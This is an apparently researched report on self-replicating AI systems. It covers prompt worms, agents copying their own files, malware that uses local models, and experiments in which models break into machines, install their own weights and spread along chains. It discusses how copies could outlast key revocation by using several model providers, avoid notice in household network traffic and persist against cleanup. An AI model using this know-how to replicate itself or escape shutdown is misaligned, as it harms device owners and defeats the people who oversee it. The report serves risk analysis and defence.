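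Without Alice, the copy would need someone to host it and a way to pay for the server and the model's replies, which are harder to get than the files. Some companies offer small servers for free, and some users have given their agents a card number or left a browser logged in to a payment account. Agents have also tried to earn money through prediction markets, small freelance jobs and new cryptocurrencies, mostly without much success. An agent that has to support itself would need to do better consistently.

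Hijacked machines would provide free hosting. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) describes an attacker who altered Cline, a software package for programmers, so that it also installed OpenClaw. The altered package reached about 4,000 machines before anyone noticed. The installed agents apparently had no particular instructions and did not spread, so, as Lemmer-Webber says, this was not a worm. But it shows that a harness like OpenClaw can end up on thousands of machines whose owners never chose to install it.

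The argument's more worrying claim is that the copies would evolve. Agents edit their own notes and instructions in normal use, so copies would soon differ. Those whose files made them better at finding hosts, or more likely to duplicate themselves, would leave more copies and become common over time, even if no agent intended this. Because the files are plain text, agents could also copy passages from each other's files and keep working.

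The experiments on prompt worms give this some support. Anthropic and EPFL passed four texts along chains of 20 agents, deleting everything except SOUL.md at each step. All four survived, and Xakep reports that some changed along the way and infected new agents better than the originals did. But the direct messages in the OpenClaw experiments got worse with copying. Variation is therefore possible, for better or worse. Selection would require many competing copies over a long period, which these single chains could not test.

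Even people who argue that agents could spread this way expect less harm from copied agents than from models that copy their own weights. The harms they foresee are scams, phishing, spam and stolen computing time, and they compare the threat to computer viruses. They reason that a model able to steal its guarded weights and run them elsewhere would be capable enough to pose a real risk of taking control from people, while copying a few text files requires no such ability. This reasoning applies to the best hosted models. The gap in required ability is smaller for open-weight models, because their weights don't have to be stolen.

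Viruses can still be expensive and hard to eliminate. In 2021, authorities in eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

### Using a model that is already there

A program doesn't need a hosted model if the machine it reaches has its own. Some recent Windows computers, sold as Copilot+ PCs, come with one. Clark's *Import AI 432* describes a 2025 prototype of such a program by Dreadnode, a security company. Malware often contacts a server that its operator controls, and defenders can look for that traffic. Dreadnode's developer wanted to know whether malware could use the victim's model instead of contacting a server.

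The prototype is a small harness around Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model that can run on a personal computer and acts here by writing short pieces of code. Its task was to find a badly configured service with administrator rights and use it to create a file. It succeeded, but the developer helped a good deal by writing special tools, because the model was fairly weak, and by using Claude Code to improve its instructions over many attempts.

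Clark describes no copying to other machines, so the prototype is evidence only that a small local model can run an attack on one computer. A worm of this kind would also have to break into other computers, and each would need a suitable model and the hardware to run it. The developer tested the prototype on a gaming desktop and thought it would otherwise work only on high-end workstations and Copilot+ PCs.

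### Who could stop them

| | Prompt worm | Copied agent | Program that borrows a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it copies | A passage of text | Agent files, plus the harness if the machine has none | A small harness and its instructions (Dreadnode's prototype made no copies) |
| What the destination must have | A working agent that reads the text and can send messages or write files | A server or computer, and access to a hosted model | A model, software to run it and strong enough hardware |
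| Model provider | Can train or filter the model to resist the text | Can revoke the access key | Has no key to revoke |
| Host | Email, chat and add-on services can remove the text | Can shut down the server | Has a role only if the machine is a rented one |
| Payment service | Has little influence, since victims pay for their own agents | Can block payments for the server and model | Has no payments to block |
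| Device owner | Can clean the agent files and use a sandbox | Can delete copies on their own machine | Can remove the program or the model |

Revoking access to the model, which rain-1 suggested in 2023, works well against copied agents because a harness can do nothing without the model's replies. If a thousand copies share one key, they all stop when the provider cancels it, and nobody has to find the machines first. But the files remain on the disks, so a copy can resume if it gets a new key.

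The same measure is poorly suited to a prompt worm, because every infected agent uses its own owner's key and the provider would have to cut off customers who are the worm's victims. Changing the model makes more sense, and Cross reports that OpenAI is training its future models to resist this kind of copying.

Revocation also works only if the system depends on one provider. A harness needs little more than a web address, a model name and a key to use a hosted model. Willison's coding agent, which Claude wrote, ran on GPT-5.5 without difficulty. A copied agent that can use several models keeps running if it loses one, so stopping it requires several companies to recognise it and act. Open-weight models make this harder still, because many companies can host the same one.

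An agent that has lost its only model cannot work out how to switch to another, so the alternative has to be set up beforehand. Each new provider must be paid and may notice the agent. The new model may also be less likely to comply, as the range from 40% to 84% in the OpenClaw experiments suggests.

None of this applies to a worm that runs its own model, like the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). Defenders would have to stop it on the machines and on the network between them.

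## Running a copied model on other machines

A worm that carries its own model is limited to the memory and processors of the machines it infects, because it doesn't use a provider's data centre. The essay *Personality self-replicators* notes that agents that copy only their text files avoid this problem by relying more on outside resources.

### Memory and transfer times

A short formula gives the memory that the weights take up:

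memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights file. Published models commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 GB. Quantisation reduces this by rounding the numbers so that each needs fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 4.5 GB, and one with 26 billion parameters needs 13 GB.

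These are minimum figures. The blog ideasfixer (2026) puts a 9-billion-parameter model at 5–6 GB in practice, with a small but noticeable loss of quality. The inference server also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token, and an agent's conversation can become very long. The operating system needs memory too, so a device with 4 GB can't hold even the 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on its own.

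The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. At 10 megabits a second, 1 TB of weights (8 trillion bits) takes 800,000 seconds to send, or about nine days. The 1 MB of text files that might make up an OpenClaw agent takes 0.8 seconds. The table applies both calculations to the four models in the experiments described below.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Time to send the 4-bit version |
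|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 53 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 1 hour |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | 2.9 hours |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | 3.4 days |

All four are open-weight models, so an infected machine doesn't have to send the weights itself. The next machine can download them from a public repository, which is usually faster because most home connections download faster than they upload.

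GLM-5.2, the largest of the four models, is free to download but hard to run, as Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings* points out. Even at 4 bits per weight, its weights would fill all the memory of 93 devices with 4 GB each.

### Splitting one model across several devices

A model that is too big for one device can still run on several. Its weights are arranged in layers that run one after another. Each layer takes a list of numbers representing the text so far and turns it into a new list for the next layer. The model can therefore be split between any two layers, with each part on a different device.

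Suppose a model has 30 layers and 15 devices hold two each. To produce one token, the first device computes layers 1 and 2 and sends the result over the network to the second device, which computes layers 3 and 4, and so on. The fifteenth device's result determines the token. The next token depends on this one, so the first device can't start on it until the fifteenth has finished. While the model writes a single reply, fourteen of the fifteen devices are always waiting.

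Splitting a model in this way adds memory but doesn't make replies faster. Each reply takes at least as long as it would on one such device with enough memory, plus the time for network transfers. The waiting devices could work on other conversations, which would increase the total output. If one device goes offline, the model stops until another takes over the missing device's layers.

### Anthropic's television boxes

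In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested how close small models are to spreading on hardware of this kind. They define a weight-based replicator as a system that spreads by installing model weights, and the software to run them, on new machines.

Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, lists five steps in the cycle. The model finds a target on the network, gains the ability to run code on it, transfers the weights and accompanying software, gets the model running there, and tries to repeat the procedure from the new machine. Zhou and Freeman tested these steps in separate experiments, with different models on different machines.

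In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to set up an inference server to run a model on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the machines included Nvidia's small Jetson Nano computers, Apple Macs, servers with Intel Xeon processors, a gaming PC, and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. These need different software, and an ordinary worm would need instructions for each type in advance. The result supports rain-1's early guess that a model could help a worm deal with machines the worm's makers had not planned for. But many of the machines were far more powerful than a household gadget.

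Although Qwen succeeded on eight of the nine types, it completed the set-up task in only 45% of attempts in its first generation. Zhou and Freeman then had each copy leave notes for the next one, and Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) reports that the success rate in later generations was between 61% and 84%. At 45%, a copy needs an average of 2.2 attempts for each working server, and at 84% it needs 1.2. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, notes that raise the success rate from 45% to 84% would nearly halve the time per copy.

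The weights were the same in every generation, so the improvement came entirely from text that the harness could store in a small file. A worm could gain experience this way without training. It could also inherit mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it repeatedly edited its own harness, but in this experiment the notes clearly helped more than they hurt.

The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which turn an ordinary television into a smart one, for about $55 each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each had 4 GB of memory. The team connected the boxes and split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across them, with two layers on each. At 4 bits per parameter, each box held less than 1 GB of weights.

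The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-token reply, about the length of a short email, would take nearly 13 minutes. Gemma4-26B-A4B needs relatively little computation because its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for any one token (hence "A4B"), although all 26 billion have to be in memory. A model of the same size without this design would probably have been even slower.

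The boxes also shared a local network. If they were in different homes and each transfer took an extra 0.05 seconds, the 15 transfers needed for each token would add 0.75 seconds, or nearly 30%, to the time it takes.

This experiment shows that a model of useful size can run on very cheap hardware. The researchers divided the model and put the pieces in place, so the model did not install itself.

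### GLM-5.2 and the emulated network

The experiment closest to a worm used eight computers in Google's cloud, each running an emulator, a program that imitates an Android device. The researchers started an agent on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each.

The researchers made the entry step trivial by having every emulated device accept connections without a password or other authentication through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers control a device from another computer. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes them as saying that their result is therefore an upper bound on real-world success.

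GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. The small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in order. Infobae reports that access to a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help a small model, because the small model couldn't produce the right questions.

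Some real devices also have the open port used in the test. Centrum.cz cites research by the security company Synthient on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes. Some cheap boxes left the factory with this debugging port open and hardly any authentication. Standard versions of Android keep the port off until the owner turns it on, so the test conditions resemble the least secure devices on the market, but not household electronics in general.

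The more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The emulated devices were too small to run it, so it worked from a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model from Meta, on each device. The published results contain no evidence that the Llama copies could have kept spreading without GLM-5.2, and switching off its server would presumably have ended the spread. In this respect the system resembled a copied agent that uses a hosted model, except that it also left a small model on each machine.

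Nolan quotes criticism of the study from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux. Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the targets had no protection. In his view, the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still fell short of what its headline claimed.

He is right about the headline if it means that a small model has spread by itself across household devices. His point about instructions is weaker, because the experiment tested whether models can spread, and a person who wanted a worm would also tell the model to spread. Testing whether models would spread unprompted would require a different experiment.

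GLM-5.2 can complete the replication sequence but is far too big for the devices' memory. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B can run on cheap hardware, at least when split, but can't yet complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this current gap between the ability replication requires and the memory the devices have.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and they think small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. Some news reports made this sound more definite. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

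The forecast is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The researchers extended the trend for models with up to 30 billion parameters until it reached GLM-5.2's score. The index measures general ability, and the researchers describe it as only an approximate indicator for this purpose.

The date is uncertain. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to pass, so a lower score than its own might also be enough, which would bring the date forward. The date could also be later, because the small models failed mainly at combining steps, and a model could raise its index score by getting better at short, separate questions without becoming reliable over a long task. The forecast also assumes that the port is open. Even a successful model with 30 billion parameters would need 15 GB at 4 bits, so it would have to be split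 across at least four of these machines, and in practice more.

A model of this size has already spread to other machines in tests, which supports the forecast. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, copied itself to servers in three further countries, taking about 50 minutes per hop on average. Palisade Research ran the tests, and agents had to break into their targets. This suggests the ability may be closer than Anthropic's results for small models imply, at least where the hardware is good enough.

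Nobody appears to have published a test since October that settles the question. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune still called the danger theoretical. In Daily Dispatch's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets*, Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said the findings were unsurprising and matched other recent work, but that no one had independently verified them.

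Infobae adds that Anthropic sells closed models and benefits commercially from the idea that open weights are dangerous. This is a good reason for another laboratory to repeat the experiments, though, as the article says, it doesn't make their results false.

### How slow would it be?

A worm of this kind would be far slower than ordinary malware. Zhou and Freeman estimate that setting up an inference server on a new host would take Qwen3.5-9B 28–51 hours and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71–150 hours. They base these estimates on the number of tokens that set-up required and the speed of the machines. Gemma's range corresponds to 100,000–210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second. Nobody has timed a complete installation on these machines.

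For a small model, transferring the weights accounts for little of the delay. Gemma's 13 GB would take about three hours to transfer over a slow connection, but working out how to run them would take days. The 50-minute hops in Palisade's tests also suggest that most of the delay comes from the machines' processors.

Tom's Hardware contrasts this with conventional worms, which can run on a new machine within seconds and reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. It also calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. That is the total work, but the elapsed time would be much shorter because every new copy would also infect devices. Starting from one device, the worm would pass two million after 21 doublings. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, and at three days per doubling this would take about nine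 weeks.

Nine weeks is an ideal case, which assumes that each copy works, quickly finds another vulnerable device and is never switched off. AFP reported in Daily Dispatch that the researchers consider their own estimate of the spread rough, because it draws on one type of device and one past botnet. Still, the calculation shows why slow copying doesn't by itself rule out a large outbreak.

Someone who only wanted a fast worm would have little reason to have a model work out every installation. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid, in which conventional code does the routine work and a model handles unexpected conditions. Such a worm could keep most of the speed of ordinary malware and wouldn't need a model running constantly on every device. This design seems more likely in the near future than the one Anthropic studied, for the same reason that a worm's builder would copy a harness instead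 of having the model rewrite it each time.

### Would anyone notice?

Model weights are large, so moving them creates traffic that defenders could look for. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (June 2026), which covered an earlier study, experts argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that multi-gigabyte transfers and constant communication between the parts of a split model would make the activity on the television boxes very easy to detect.

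The objection is strong for GLM-5.2 and for company networks, but weaker for small models in people's homes. A 4.5 GB download is about the size of a high-definition film, which these boxes are designed to play, and few households monitor their traffic.

The parts of a model may also exchange less data than Tom's Hardware assumes. For each token, a box passes on a list of a few thousand numbers, perhaps 10 KB. At 0.39 tokens a second, that is about 4 KB a second, far less than a video stream, although the amount rises when the model reads a long input. The pattern of the traffic would be more suspicious than its volume. Television boxes normally receive video from a few large services. They don't normally send gigabytes to strangers or exchange data all day with boxes in other homes. An internet provider could see this more easily than the owner could.

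### How much computing power would it have?

Zhou and Freeman also estimated how much text a very successful replicator could generate on its hosts. If a fleet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, ran one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B on every 15 devices, it would support about 133,000 copies. At the measured speed, these would produce some 52,000 tokens a second in total. The researchers estimate that matching this output would take no more than about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which data centres use to run AI models.

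Forty chips' worth of computing power is very little for two million hijacked devices, though Tom's Hardware calls the comparison messy. Zhou and Freeman reply that a real replicator could use other hardware and different models, and wouldn't need to put weights on every device. Better machines would help, but they are usually harder to break into, and their owners watch them more closely.

The low figure is a good argument against the fear that a worm on household gadgets could assemble enough computing power to run or train a highly capable AI. It is less relevant to the harm that botnets usually do. Centrum.cz notes that operators of existing botnets use millions of such devices to relay other people's internet traffic without the owners' knowledge. Relaying traffic takes a network connection but hardly any computation, so a worm with very little computing power could still be useful to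 a criminal.

Chandrasekaran thinks people who use AI to improve their own attacks are currently the bigger threat. The evidence so far favours his view, since such attacks are already happening and nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself on real household devices.

### Why slow spread could still be hard to stop

Anthropic's main reply to these objections is that even a slow, weak replicator could be hard to get rid of, because it would have no central server or account to shut down. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers' image of a "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured devices. The researchers don't claim to know that replication will take this form, and they also mention a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly and one that tricks people into paying for its computing.

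A self-replicating AI would be hard to stop because no central switch could turn off every copy, but the same is true of conventional worms. Defenders have dealt with those device by device, and internet providers have had some success. When providers quarantined customers whose devices were infected with the Mirai botnet, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers were not notified, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The second figure is probably so high because restarting a device removed Mirai. A worm that stored its weights and start-up instructions on the device could be more persistent.

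These percentages give a rough idea of how slowly a replicator would have to spread for cleaning to keep up with it. If cleaning removes 92% of infections in 14 days, the infected population shrinks as long as it would otherwise take more than about four days to double. At 74%, it shrinks only if doubling would take more than about seven days. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, which is slow enough that a quarantine by defenders could determine whether the infected population grows or shrinks.

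A split model would be even more vulnerable, because losing one box stops all fifteen. If boxes dropped out at the same rate as Mirai infections without notification, a group of 15 with no spares would lose its first member after about 17 hours on average, but setting up another group would take it at least 71 hours. Spare boxes with the same layers would keep the group running longer but leave fewer devices for new copies.

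## Experiments on the whole replication cycle

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, began testing whether language models were capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation". The term covers a model obtaining money and computers, making working copies of itself, and coping with obstacles. The centre's evaluation team, which soon became a separate organisation called METR, gave agents built on GPT-4 and Claude a series of tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

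GPT-4 and Claude are hosted models, so agents running on them had no access to their own weights and had to install a substitute model. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) lists the substitutes used in several early tests. METR's agents had to rent a server from Amazon and install GPT-J, a small open-weight model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later set similar tasks for Gemini 1.0 and o1, using another small model, Mistral 7B. Even an agent that fully succeeded would have installed a model far too weak to repeat the process.

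The comparison also describes the agent software in METR's test as "DIY". This presumably means that the model had to write an agent itself, whereas DeepMind's test used an existing one and OpenAI's did not include that step. So researchers were interested early on in whether a model could write agent software, but they tested this as a separate exercise. Their own harness ran the model throughout.

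### Copies on machines that agents could already use

In December 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two open-weight models had copied themselves without human help. Each model had ten trials. According to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue*, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of its trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. These agents copied the weights they were running on, which a hosted model cannot do.

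Critics pointed out that the agents made the copies on machines they already controlled. The agents therefore had no defences to get past, and copying files takes little ability. The more interesting result was that the models worked out the steps from a short instruction.

The same group's larger test, published in March 2025, gave each of 32 models ten trials. This time, the copy had to run in a separate container, a closed-off part of a computer that behaves much like another machine. A login service created the container when an agent presented the credentials given in its instructions. The container had a graphics processor and some basic software. Pan and colleagues had deliberately left several items off the list of software that the harness needed, so the copy wouldn't start if the agent only followed the list. A trial succeeded if the copy's inference server and harness both ran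 in the new container and answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest success rate, 70%, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a decent home computer, had a rate of 30%. The models' plans were often vague at first. In one run, Qwen2.5-72B planned only to get an access token, start the container and "replicate myself" inside it. Over 32 steps it filled in the details, including which script would start its inference server. The researchers had written that script along with the rest of the harness, and it was already in the folder.

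In a harder version, the target had missing software tools, restricted network access or too little disk space, and some agents still succeeded.

Ten trials give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten trials about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 models that never succeeded may have been able to do it.

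Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and DeepMind reported poorer results because their tests did not bring out the models' full abilities, and they published their own harness so that others could check. They are probably partly right, since a harness can make a large difference to the results, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's included a Bitcoin wallet, for example, while the Fudan agents received their credentials at the start.

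### RepliBench and the problem of testing parts

The UK's AI Security Institute took a different approach in 2025 and tested the parts of replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided it into four domains:

- obtaining resources, such as money and rented servers
- exfiltrating weights, or copying them out of the system where their owner keeps them
- replicating onto compute, or installing a working agent on a new machine
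- persisting there for a long time.

The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families (the institute's web page says 201 tasks). The five models tested could rent servers from cloud companies, write ordinary programs that spread by themselves, and take weights from a weakly protected system. They struggled to pass the identity checks companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

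Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure, since a model needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to score 50%.

A model that can pass each task separately might still fail the whole replication cycle, partly because the chances of success multiply. If an agent passes one task from each domain 80% of the time, it will pass all four in a row only 41% of the time. A full run is also harder because the agent has to continue from whatever state it left behind, whereas researchers prepare a clean environment for each separate task. The agent might have left a nearly full disk, or a conversation so long that the login details no longer fit in the model's input.

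An agent that fails at one part of the replication cycle may still be able to replicate. For example, an agent that breaks into servers doesn't need to rent them, so it never faces an identity check.

Air and colleagues also cite later figures from the institute, in which success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These scores come from controlled tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed on the open internet, where it would face working defences and companies that close suspicious accounts.

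As these scores rose, the large AI companies gave them less weight. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for requiring stronger safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### Palisade: breaking in, copying and repeating

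Air and colleagues work with Palisade Research, the group behind the 50-minute hops between countries. Their May 2026 study includes more than 1,000 runs. They say they were the first, as far as they know, to have a model break into a machine and install a complete working copy of itself there.

In the basic set-up, an agent ran in one container on a server with graphics processors, and a second container held a web application with a security flaw. Each application had only one flaw, which was one of four common types. The researchers gave the agent a single instruction to break into the named target, find login details, and copy the model, the harness and the instructions onto the target. The agent had to discover the flaw and choose how to transfer and install everything. Nobody intervened during a run, and the harness carried out every command without requiring approval.

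The open-weight models ran in existing coding agents. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B used Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source agent, and the smaller models used Qwen Code CLI. The hosted models used a custom harness with one tool for running commands.

A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests on the target. The paper's main percentages exclude runs in which the agent refused the task, so the last column below includes them, using the same counts.

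| Model | Weights installed | Working copies / runs without refusal | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
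| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |

Progress was very fast. Opus went from 6% with the May 2025 version to 81% with the February 2026 version, and GPT went from 0% with the August 2025 version to 33% with the March 2026 version. Several stronger models have come out since and would presumably do better still.

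Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, but the comparison is loose because the two models used different harnesses and installed different weights. The open-weight agents could also hand the copying to a second agent with an empty context, while the hosted models did everything in one session. With so few runs, each model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

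For most models, breaking into the target was easier than replicating on it. Opus 4.5 got full control of the target in all 37 of its runs and started an inference server in 26, but only 6 of those servers answered a request. Opus 4.6 started 34 servers and got answers from 29, so nearly all of the difference between the two models comes from getting a large model to run properly on a new machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B got full control of the target 30 times but started the second agent only 15 times, and 9 of those agents finished the job. The researchers say that when a second agent started but did not finish, the usual cause was a conversation that outgrew the model's input limit or a transfer that took too long. A better harness could fix both problems, so these results may understate what the models can do.

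### From one copy to a chain

A worm's copies must be able to make further copies. The experiments did not show that Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 could spread in this way, because each left behind a machine running Qwen, so the next hop would depend on Qwen's ability.

For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers saved the exact state of a machine that an agent had set up, then started many new runs from that state against another target. The success rate was 9% on the second hop (10 of 114 runs) and 6% on the third (6 of 94, excluding 327 refusals). The copies hadn't become worse at breaking in, since they got full control of the second target in 94% of runs, compared with 64% for the first. But the targets had different flaws, so the rates for the three hops are not directly comparable.

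Saving successful copies also made the chain much easier to complete, because the researchers could continue from a rare success as often as they liked. An agent that never refused and had only one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in 930 tries (roughly 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, calculated from the unrounded rates).

They removed this help in a separate test with Qwen3.6-27B and four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to the agent on the Canadian server. It broke into the next machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the instruction and started a new agent, which did the same. The researchers stopped the experiment after three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. At 33% per hop, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so this chain is stronger evidence that unattended replication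 is possible than that it is reliable.

The targets were easy to attack. Their web applications stored login details for the whole server, which real ones rarely do, and they had no firewall or intrusion detection. The agents also knew which machine to attack, and every target had a graphics processor with enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding such machines on the internet with flaws that an open-weight model can exploit. Experts who spoke to Live Science agreed with Chandrasekaran that people using AI for their own attacks are the bigger threat.

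### A worm loose on a small network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a laboratory worm from CleverHans Lab that avoided part of the hardware problem. Only infected machines with a graphics processor had to run the model, so the worm could also spread to office computers and small connected devices. Its builders came mainly from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

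In June 2026, the team released the worm in the most realistic setting so far, an isolated virtual network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows and the software of connected devices. Each machine had a flaw or weak configuration common in company networks. In 15 seven-day runs with no human involvement, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or about 62% of the network. The longest line of descent had seven generations, and the average for a run was about five.

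The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, by reading the published advisories during the run and working out attacks from them. Unlike WannaCry, this worm could gain new methods of entry as it spread, which would leave companies less time to install patches.

The experiment is also the best evidence that the harness matters. Small models used as attackers repeat attacks that have already failed, forget passwords they found earlier, lose track of which machine they are connected to, and write code with syntax errors. To address this, the Toronto team built an elaborate harness that split the work into phases, gave the model narrow questions, stored discoveries in a separate memory, and supplied technical guidance when the model needed it. The researchers believe that small models failed in earlier tests mainly because they lacked this information,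 and that they can reason well enough when they have it.

If that is right, the earlier conclusion that a harness is easy to write may not hold for small models. A simple agent loop may be enough for a strong model, but a model small enough to fit on one graphics processor may need a harness designed by a team of specialists. Copies of the worm could alter their own code when it failed, but nobody has shown that the worm's model could have written the original framework.

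The network was also more vulnerable than a real one, because the researchers had put a weakness on every machine and no defenders responded. But they deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide, and the experiment ran for only seven days. The result therefore gives no clear estimate of how far such a worm would get in a company with ordinary security.

### How many attempts a copy needs

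A copy that makes *n* attempts on new machines before someone removes it, each with probability *p* of success, produces *n* × *p* further copies on average, the same product used in the estimates for OpenClaw agents. As a rough rule, the number of copies grows if this product is above 1 and eventually falls to zero if it is below 1.

At an 81% success rate, a copy needs two attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. At 33%, it needs four, since three produce an average of exactly one. The 9% and 6% rates from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's later hops require 12 and 16 attempts. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, so 12 attempts in a row would take 6 to 12 hours.

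A low success rate therefore hinders a worm much less than it would a person who needed one particular attack to work. It matters most when each copy gets only one try. Five consecutive hops then succeed 0.81⁵ = 35% of the time at the higher rate, but only 0.33⁵ = 0.4% at the lower one. If each copy can try *n* times, with a chance *p* of success per try, the chance of completing a hop becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of completing all five rises quickly with *n*.

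| Attempts allowed at each hop | Five hops at 33% per attempt | Five hops at 81% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 35% |
| 3 | 17% | 97% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The 81% column assumes a model as capable as Opus 4.6 that can also copy its own weights. The experiments included no such model. If Opus made the first copy and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had to make the next four at its first-hop rate of 19%, five hops without retries would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

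With four attempts per copy and a 33% success rate, each copy produces 1.33 more on average. An outbreak from a single machine would still die out about 43% of the time, because the first few copies may all fail to replicate by chance. An attacker who started on five machines would reduce that risk to about 1.5%.

All of these figures assume that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same, but probably neither is true. If a third of all machines have a flaw the model can exploit and the rest have none, the success rate on a randomly chosen machine is 33%, but after a failure only an attempt on a different machine can succeed. Failures can also be correlated across machines. A copy with a damaged harness may fail repeatedly and pass the damage on if it does succeed, and a model that refuses an instruction once may refuse it again on the next machine. The success rate would also fall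 as the worm used up the easy targets, which eventually limits any outbreak on a network of 33 machines.

Air and colleagues argue that people would respond too slowly, citing a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In ten days, a copy could make 240 to 480 attempts at Palisade's speed, and even a 6% success rate would produce at least 14 new copies. But the ten-day median comes from ordinary intrusions, and a program that takes over a company's graphics processors might attract attention much sooner. The copy would also have to find hundreds of suitable machines, and the experiments on servers with graphics processors did not test whether it could.

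### Who supplied the harness

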